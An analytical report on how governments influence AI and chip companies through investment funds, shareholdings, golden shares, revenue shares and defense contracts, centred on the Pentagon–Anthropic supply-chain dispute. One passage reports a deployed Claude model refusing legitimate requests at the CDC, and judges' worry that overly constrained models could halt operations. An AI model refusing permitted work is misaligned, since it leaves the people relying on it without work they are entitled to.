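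In January 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new guidance for government investment funds. It told officials not to set up funds to attract companies to their area, and encouraged them to reduce or drop local investment quotas. It told county governments to strictly limit new funds. It also said officials should judge a fund on its whole portfolio over its full life, so that managers would not be punished for every failed company.

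The first measures address the cause of the copied projects. Tolerating losses should help with managers' long-standing reluctance to risk investing in young companies. In 2018, only about a quarter of guidance fund investments went to companies in the seed or start-up stage. But the more losses officials tolerate, the harder it becomes to tell an honest failure from a favor to a friend. The reforms did not quickly bring back private investors, and the state supplied over 90% of private equity commitments in the year of the reforms.

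The government is relying on these funds more as its budgets tighten. RAND found that direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have leveled off or declined since about 2022, while the state increasingly acts as an investor.

### Effects on innovation and capacity

Researchers have better evidence of where the funds invest than of what they achieve. *Can government-guided funds promote innovation output in strategic emerging enterprises?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) reports a positive correlation between guidance funds and innovation output, based on 9,138 observations of 731 listed Chinese companies between 2010 and 2023.

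Fund managers may choose companies that were already innovative. Zhao and Zhang tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, a method that isolates differences in funding caused by an outside factor. It works only if that factor affects innovation solely through funding. The sample also leaves out companies that never went public, which probably makes the funds look better than they are.

The evidence on productivity is less encouraging, though it concerns subsidies rather than guidance funds. *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) examines an industrial plan whose priorities many guidance funds share, comparing how listed companies inside and outside the targeted industries changed after the plan began. Targeted companies seemed to receive more innovation subsidies, but there was little statistical evidence that they became more productive or profitable,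 spent more on research or filed more patents. Supporters of guidance funds would expect better results from investors with their own money at stake, but that advantage may be small because so much of the money comes from the state.

The strongest evidence that the funds add investment comes from the trade war of 2018 and 2019. Chen, Gong and Li (2026), in *Industrial policy in a new era*, found that government venture funds kept investing in the manufacturing industries that American tariffs targeted, while private capital withdrew overall. In those industries, at least, the state was not just supplying money that private investors would have provided anyway. But a 2014 study cited by Luong and colleagues found that guidance funds crowded out private investors in mature venture capital markets, where private finance is plentiful.

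Guidance funds can fill financing gaps, as one did in the city of Weifang. Shengrui Transmission had developed an eight-speed car transmission but could not finance mass production. The city set up a fund for the company, with 13.2 million yuan in equity and 100 million yuan in debt, to build a production line. This account comes from the director of the city's finance bureau, who had reason to present the fund as a success.

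Guidance funds also invested in BOE, the world's largest maker of displays, and CATL, the largest maker of lithium-ion batteries, according to Wei and colleagues. Both might have found other investors. The argument that companies needed state money is stronger for memory chips, because factories cost billions of dollars and take years to become profitable. Yangtze Memory, which Unigroup founded in 2016 with the Big Fund and the province of Hubei, kept operating after Unigroup collapsed. Fortune (2024) describes the overall record in chips as mixed, with notable failures and scandals as well as high-profile successes. Private investors would probably not have built all of this capacity, but none of these studies measures whether it was worth the wasted money.

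Luong and colleagues conclude that guidance funds are very likely better than what the Chinese government might otherwise use, such as cash handouts or direct state ownership. That is a low standard. They stress that the best results come from funds whose sponsors accept some risk and let professionals make the decisions.

### State stakes in frontier AI companies

China's leading AI start-ups began with private money, and state investors joined later. Fortune (2026), citing the data company PitchBook, reports that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. Total investment in Chinese AI companies was then about $10 billion to $11 billion a year, less than half its 2021 peak.

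WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) used Chinese corporate filings to trace the shareholders of five frontier developers, following each fund back to its ultimate owners. The figures are from August 2026. Most cover only the Chinese operating company, and some groups have also had a parent company abroad.

| Company | State holding | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Founder, with 81.6% |
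| Moonshot AI | 18.1% | Founder, with 51.8% |
| StepFun | Shanghai state investors, share not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| MiniMax | No figure | Founder, through extra voting rights |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |

Eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot through investment funds and partnerships, and none of them appears on its share register. The largest holder among them is the national pension fund, with 7.4%. These investors are several contracts away from the company and may have no direct say in it. The state has also been taking more visible positions in Moonshot. Cheng (2026) reported in May 2026 that a Beijing government AI fund and the state telecom company China Mobile had joined its shareholders.

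The state holds a tiny stake in DeepSeek, but one with unusual rights. The company raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026, its first outside funding, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion). Earlier reports had named the Big Fund as the lead investor, but the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

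All the other investors except the national AI industry fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights, and leave their money there for five years. The AI fund bought voting shares directly and was free to sell them, according to a report by The Information that The Standard carried. Big Fund III supplied nearly all of the AI fund's money, so it has an indirect interest in DeepSeek.

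The 0.28% figure is probably out of date, because DeepSeek raised another $15 billion in October 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the round at nearly $16 billion and reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

### What a minority stake controls

With a 0.28% stake, the AI fund cannot outvote a shareholder with over 80%. It mainly gains information, because Chinese company law lets direct shareholders read minutes and financial reports. An essay in American Affairs warned that guidance funds' monitoring of private companies' finances could be coercive.

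The Communist Party and the government can influence major decisions at AI companies without owning shares in them. In late April 2026, the state planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to accept American capital without its approval. According to Fortune, Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus had alarmed Beijing and prompted the instruction. The founders still controlled their companies, but the instruction limited whom they could sell shares to. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open. In China, the Party can make some of those decisions regardless of who owns the company, so the size of the state's stake is a poor measure of its control.

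The stake matters more financially. It lets the state supply capital when private investors retreat and share in the profits if the company succeeds. The company gains a well-connected shareholder, since guidance funds often help the companies they back get local tax breaks, office space and subsidies. The stake also determines how much the state loses directly if the company fails. At DeepSeek's June valuation, the AI fund's 0.28% stake was worth about 1.1 billion yuan, a small fraction of what Liang had invested that month.

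## Defense and national-laboratory contracts with AI companies

A government can influence an AI company without owning any of it, by choosing what to buy and on what terms. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies. It then had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over who may limit the military's use of a model. The Pentagon did more than switch suppliers, as an ordinary customer would, and two courts have disagreed about whether it was allowed to.

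### The four agreements of 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*). The office wanted their help developing AI agents for various missions. Google's award also covered cloud services (Kelly, 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*). At the same time, xAI made its products available for agencies to buy (Axios, 2025, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*).

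Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Such agreements are largely exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so the Pentagon and the company can negotiate accounting and intellectual property terms that ordinary defense contracts fix in advance. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a larger production contract without a new competition.

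A contract's ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, and it can spend far less. According to its June 2025 contract notice, the Pentagon committed less than $2 million to OpenAI at signing.

Anthropic agreed to build prototypes tuned on Pentagon data, help officials anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI, and exchange performance data. Under the agreement, the government did not order a new frontier model or gain ownership of an existing one. Claude was already running on classified networks through the software company Palantir, and national security agencies had been using a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025.

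### Renting a model and owning a weapon design

The US government keeps the warhead designs, the test data and most of the staff when it replaces the contractor at a weapons laboratory. If an AI company loses a Pentagon contract, however, the company keeps the model, the training methods and the people who could build the next model.

The Pentagon does have firm control over the copy it is running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how this works for Claude:

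1. Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model's security and behavior before approving it. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type.
4. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests.

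The limits in Anthropic's usage policy are purely contractual. If a military unit broke them, Anthropic could not block the unit and might never find out. However, the Pentagon has little control over the next model. It could keep running an old copy if its license allowed, but frontier models improve so quickly that the copy would soon fall behind.

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic had already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It agreed to remove most of the remaining limits but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

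On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

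Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

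Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that today's models are too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He did not rule out such weapons forever, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. On surveillance, he objected partly to the law itself, which lets the government buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

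President Trump ended the talks 73 minutes before the deadline. In a social media post, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

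### The supply chain designations

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3 under two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from the military's national security computer systems. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert such a system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can apply more broadly. Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of these powers, in September 2025.

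Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum the day before. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had sought a role in approving operational decisions. He also complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on March 4, a day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

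Neither law supported everything Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers later told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could also use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

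Even in this narrower form, the designation could cost Anthropic much more than losing an ordinary contract. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full set of government actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the consequences of working with it. The Pentagon's power to warn off other customers gave it far more influence over the company than the modest amount it had from its own purchases.

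### Two courts and the rehearing request

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's actions on March 26. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

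Lin gave her full ruling on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin saw the March 4 email as further evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext.

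The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Lin also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law in a 2–1 decision. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described the designation as a decision to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found Hegseth's judgment reasonable, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

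Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model does not fully answer this concern, because a model can be trained to refuse requests and then do so without the company's involvement. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency blamed the company. Testing can catch many such refusals before deployment, but it cannot cover every situation that might arise in a war.

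At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao both stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That applies to every supplier's models, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's. The reason must be the company's restrictions or the Pentagon's distrust of it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

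Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they conflict over whether the government was punishing speech. One designation remains in effect and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin struck down the other and blocked the government-wide ban.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

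### Who should set the limits

The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over a company's terms of service. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a technology the military relies on, because commanders then cannot be sure it will work when they need it.

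As an example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

Anthropic's argument about reliability is like those of other manufacturers, who often state what a product cannot safely do and may know its failures better than the customer does. Its argument about surveillance is harder to defend as a contract term. If the law allows too much surveillance, Congress can change it for every agency and supplier, whereas Anthropic's terms covered one product and the Pentagon could switch to another. Anthropic responds that Congress has not yet acted, and that the company should not have to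 supply the tool in the meantime.

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, which Amodei called its "prerogative". The principle that elected officials should decide on military force supports a refusal to buy from Anthropic, but barring other contractors from using its products in their military work needs a further reason. If Claude really might fail in combat, the exclusion makes sense, because a contractor could build the same fault into a weapon. But if the Pentagon mainly wanted to make an example of the company, the exclusion penalizes speech.

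Other suppliers don't know which view will prevail. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in a narrow definition.

### What rival companies accepted

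Hegseth's January order also applied to Anthropic's rivals. By late February, xAI had signed an agreement and Google was close to signing one, according to Common Dreams, citing the New York Times.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. A few days later, OpenAI said the two sides had added language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI kept control of its safety filters and planned to supply the models only through the cloud.

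OpenAI's terms look similar to the ones Anthropic wanted, but the weapons clause depends on rules the government can change. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, the clause would relax too, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed until the company agreed to lift it. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI was a direct competitor and had just won business that Anthropic was losing. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

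### Models and computers at the national laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories also buy access to commercial models. In July 2025, Lawrence Livermore was preparing to offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff for research on subjects including nuclear deterrence and materials. In December 2025, the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, for its Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to science.

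The Pentagon dispute soon affected the national laboratories. After Trump's order, NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. Materials scientists could lose a research tool because of a disagreement over autonomous weapons. Lin later ruled the Energy Department's orders unlawful.

At Los Alamos, the government has more control over the hardware. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's existing Venado supercomputer, for use by scientists at the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said its work on nuclear security would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. It thus publicly claimed some role in reviewing nuclear work a year before Hegseth objected to giving any vendor a veto.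 But reviewing uses in advance is much less intrusive than approving them during an operation, and OpenAI did not say it could overrule the laboratory.

In October 2025, the Energy Department announced new computers that companies would help pay for. At Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle were to build Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. At Oak Ridge, the chipmaker AMD was to supply Lux, due in early 2026, and Discovery, a larger machine due for delivery in 2028. A department official told reporters that the department would provide the site for the Oak Ridge machines, the companies would provide the computers and the capital, and both would share the computing power.

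| Computer | Who pays | Who owns the hardware | Who gets the computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | Government bought the computer; price of OpenAI's model not announced | Government | Three weapons laboratories |
| Equinox and Solstice, Argonne | Partly Nvidia and Oracle; amounts not announced | Not announced | Public researchers and industry; shares not announced |
| Lux and Discovery, Oak Ridge | About $1 billion of public and private money; split not announced | Not announced | Department and companies; shares not announced |

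The missing shares matter because each 10% of Solstice is 10,000 chips, as many as Equinox has in total. If companies took most of the computing time, the department would mainly be providing them with a site and power. If scientists took most of it, the companies would be contributing a lot to public research and would presumably expect something else in return, such as future orders.

Discovery and Lux also differed in how their suppliers were chosen. Oak Ridge invited bids for Discovery in 2024, as laboratories usually do for large supercomputers. The department announced Lux only about six months before it was due to start, and presented the private investment as a way to get computers much faster than ordinary procurement allows. Because the terms are unpublished, taxpayers cannot compare the time saved with the computing time given up.

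### Who depends on whom

The military could replace Anthropic, but not immediately. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon had agreements with three of them. He still required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove it.

The government wanted Anthropic's newest technology even while calling the company a security risk, and this weakened its threat to stop buying. In April 2026, a month after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on it.

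Anthropic depended on the government less for sales than for its reputation with other customers. OpenAI and Google are in a similar position, since $100 million a year is a small sum for companies of their size. The Pentagon can play them off against one another as long as several have comparable models and at least one will accept its terms. If one company had a much better model, or if all of them insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept the developer's limits, use an inferior model or force a company to comply. The Cairo Review predicts that once frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand guaranteed access and the right to override the developer.

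The laboratories have protected themselves somewhat better on hardware. Argonne's new machines use Nvidia chips and Oak Ridge's use AMD chips, so the department could shift future orders between the two. It would be harder to replace a model that scientists had built their work around, a problem Livermore's staff could have faced in March 2026.

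## Government shareholdings, golden shares and revenue shares

The Pentagon's contracts gave it no share of the AI companies' profits and no vote in how they are run. A shareholding gives a government any dividends and the proceeds from selling the shares, and usually a vote on matters such as who sits on the board. Three American deals from 2025 show that a government can have either a financial claim or a vote without the other.

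| Company | Government's claim on money | Government's say | What the company received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | Must vote with the board, with exceptions | $8.9 billion in grants it had already won |
| US Steel | None | Vetoes over named decisions, and one director | Approval of its sale to a Japanese company |
| Nvidia and AMD | 15% of certain chip sales to China | None | Export licenses |

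### Intel

Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided more than $52 billion for American chipmaking. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release $8.9 billion to Intel in return for up to 433.3 million shares, at an average price of $20.47, which was below the market price.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, sets out the terms. About $5.7 billion was the unpaid remainder of an ordinary CHIPS Act grant, and the other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. A third party holds the shares for the $3.2 billion and releases them to the government as Intel receives the money. If Intel doesn't receive all of it, the government still gets half of the remaining shares for free, and Intel cancels the rest.

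The government also received warrants that let it buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel can still sell the business, but if it did so while its shares traded at $50, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $12 billion, at the other shareholders' expense.

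The US government received ordinary voting shares in Intel, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said before the deal, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), that they would be non-voting. The government promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. It has no board seat or special right to information.

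This arrangement strengthens Intel's directors. If every share were voted and the government held its full 9.9%, shareholders who opposed the board would need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win a majority. If the government's shares were non-voting, they would need just over half.

The government gave up some control to get the shares. Intel's earlier grant agreement had tied payments to construction milestones, generally barred share buybacks for five years and required Intel to share excess profits, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The new deal released Intel from the earlier obligations as far as the law allowed, except those for Secure Enclave. Intel also announced that the profit-sharing and claw-back terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received would end. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the government exchanged specific rights for a financial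 claim and did not gain residual control.

Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) put taxpayers' return on the stake at 375% after a year. If that is measured from the $8.9 billion, the full holding was worth about $42 billion in August 2026. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion on General Motors. It had invested nearly $50 billion for about 60% of the company during the financial crisis, though mainly to prevent a collapse.

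### The lawsuit over the Intel stake

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department in March 2026. Paisner (2026) argues in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* that no law allows the government to acquire stock in Intel, and that the CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees but not shares. He wants the court to cancel the shares. Intel had warned investors in a filing that a court could find the deal unauthorized.

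He also argues that the directors gave in to threats. About two weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) recounts court documents first reported by WIRED. According to Intel's notes of a call, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that the proposed economic terms were not attractive. The directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers respond that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

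Paisner's claim that Intel received nothing meaningful is too strong. By June 2025 Intel had earned only $850 million in unpaid grant money, and the deal removed the further milestones it would have had to meet to collect the rest of the ordinary grant. But a fair price would not give the department a legal power it lacked, so Paisner's first argument could succeed even if his second fails.

The case moved from a Delaware court to a federal one in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear it on December 10, 2026. The result could affect other companies because the Commerce Department has since used CHIPS Act money in the same way. In May 2026 it announced letters of intent to give nine quantum computing companies about $2 billion in return for minority stakes.

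### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share gives a government vetoes over named company decisions, whatever its economic stake. The US government obtained one in June 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel. It put in no money and has no claim on the profits. It can appoint one independent director, and the company needs the president's consent to:

- cut or delay the investments that Nippon promised
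- change US Steel's name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home outside the United States
- move production or jobs abroad
- buy a competing American business of significant size
- close or idle certain plants, or make certain decisions about trade, labor and foreign supplies.

In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It reversed the decision after Lutnick told the company that the president would use the golden share's veto to block the plan.

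This deal has a firmer legal basis than Intel's. A law on foreign investment lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, or allow it with conditions, and courts mostly cannot review that decision. The steelworkers' union objected that the deal gave the president extensive personal power over a company, but both companies had accepted the terms.

The same method would not work on a frontier AI company that stays American-owned, because there would be no foreign sale for the president to approve. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to agree to a golden share, or Congress would have to require one. Either way, the vetoes would need to be quite different, since a veto on moving the headquarters would do little to stop a company from sending its model weights abroad.

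### A cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licenses. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* groups these agreements with the Intel stake as part of a move toward direct government involvement in technology companies. But a revenue share gives the government no ownership, so it would gain nothing from a rise in the share price. On $10 billion of sales, it would collect $1.5 billion whether or not the company made a profit.

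The legal objections are serious. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars fees for export license applications. The administration later changed its method for a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. Trump set the government's share at 25%, and in January 2026 he imposed it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries. An import tariff falls outside the wording of the ban on export taxes, though a court might still consider its purpose. The companies are best placed to sue but have little reason to, because they want the licenses.

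The arrangement also gives the government a financial incentive to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds, because refusing a license now means losing revenue as well as angering the company.

### How much influence comes from the shares

Tan called Lutnick in August 2026 before announcing a $15 billion sale of new Intel shares, according to Semafor. Lutnick approved, although the government did not take part and the sale would reduce its percentage stake. The terms Intel disclosed did not require the call. A chief executive might consult any investor of that size, but few investors can also influence export rules and tariffs.

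The government had influence at Nvidia without a comparable stake. The chipmaker's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026. A little over a week later, Trump publicly called for his return, and the board unanimously reinstated him the next day. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that the company cited input from senior government officials. The board may have wanted Huang back anyway, but Trump could press the company over its leadership without the government owning any of it, as he had at Intel before the government owned shares there.

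### The proposal for OpenAI

*OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) and other articles reported in early July that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a stake of up to 5%. The company would donate the shares to help start a public wealth fund, which would pass some of the returns from AI to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the possible donation at 1% to 5% and reported that talks with White House officials had gone on for more than a year. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a larger public stake in AI companies.

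At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion earlier in 2026, the arithmetic is:

*5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion*

That is about $125 for each American. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year would distribute $1.7 billion, or roughly $5 a person. It would have to sell shares to raise that cash, unless OpenAI began paying dividends. A 1% donation would be worth $8.5 billion, or $25 a person.

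These sums could grow many times over if AI transforms the economy, which is the main reason for wanting shares instead of a single payment. They could also shrink, since OpenAI has been losing money and the fund's percentage would fall whenever the company sold new shares to other investors.

Because OpenAI would donate the shares, taxpayers would not directly risk any money on them. But the data center tax credit the company sought in 2025 could be worth about $175 billion, roughly four times the value of the stake, so officials would be making a poor trade if they accepted the shares in return for it.

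The administration would probably need Congress to set up the fund. Federal agencies must generally deposit the money they receive into the Treasury and cannot spend it without an appropriation, so they could not send the proceeds directly to citizens.

### What 5% of the votes could block

A 5% shareholder could block almost nothing alone. It would need allies with another 45% of all shares to defeat a proposal that requires a majority of them, or more than 28% to defeat one that requires two-thirds. It would have even less power at OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint and remove directors since the company's October 2025 reorganization.

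The stake might be more useful in court. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of such a company sue to enforce that duty. A 5% stake would meet this threshold, but a 1% stake would meet it only if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, where the threshold is much lower. Courts usually defer to directors on how to balance profit and purpose, so the right to sue is far weaker than a veto.

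A golden share with a specific right to veto the release of a dangerous model would give the public more control over that decision than 5% of the votes would, even if the share carried no financial stake. A larger ordinary stake would also bring control, since a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority, and one with more than half can normally choose the board.

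### When the shareholder is also the regulator

Supporters of public shareholdings argue that AI companies may capture enormous gains from technology that public research helped create and that could put many people out of work. Shares would give the public part of those gains. Voting shares could also let governments exert some of their influence through formal rights instead of private phone calls, which would make that influence easier for outsiders to follow.

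The main worry is that a government will go easy on a company it partly owns. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. Officials would not lose that money personally, but a president who had promised citizens a payment from the fund would have a reason to avoid the rule. Abdullahi (2026) notes the same conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

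The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through taxes. On $100 of taxable profit, the 21% federal corporate tax brings in $21, while a 5% stake's share of the remaining $79 is less than $4. A 5% stake in OpenAI adds fairly little to the government's interest in the industry's profits. It matters more for competition, because if a customer moves from OpenAI to an equally profitable rival, tax revenue stays about the same but the government's OpenAI shares lose value.

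A government shareholding gives officials a reason to favor the company. In 2025 the Commerce Department's lawyer told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. In June 2026 Trump said that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel, and Intel's shares rose (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). Apple may have had good commercial reasons for such a deal, but Intel's competitors cannot easily tell whether a customer chose Intel for its chips or to please the president.

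A government stake can also hurt the company. Intel warned that government ownership could bring new restrictions abroad, where it earned 76% of its revenue in 2024. An AI company could face a similar problem if foreign governments feared that Washington might use its shares to influence how the company's models treated them.

Non-voting shares would keep officials from using votes to put political pressure on a company. But the government would still have a financial conflict of interest, and the public would have no formal say in the company. An independent fund would go further, because its managers could hold the shares under their own legal duties, publish how they vote, and stay out of decisions on regulation and government contracts. Kalash recommends a similar separation of roles.

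What the fund owned would matter as much as who ran it. A fund that held only OpenAI shares would still give the government a reason to favor OpenAI. Owning an equal percentage of every leading AI company would reduce that problem, but the government would then have a reason to protect those companies from new competitors. A fund spread across the whole stock market would have the weakest conflict of interest, but it would give the public a much smaller share of any gains that went mainly to AI companies.

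## Legal powers to direct or stop a private AI developer

The US government can give orders to an AI company even if it owns no shares in the company and buys nothing from it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two newest models offline worldwide by sending the company a letter about exports. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets officials require companies to fill government purchase orders before those of other customers and to hand over information. A 1948 law still allows the president to seize a factory in narrow circumstances.

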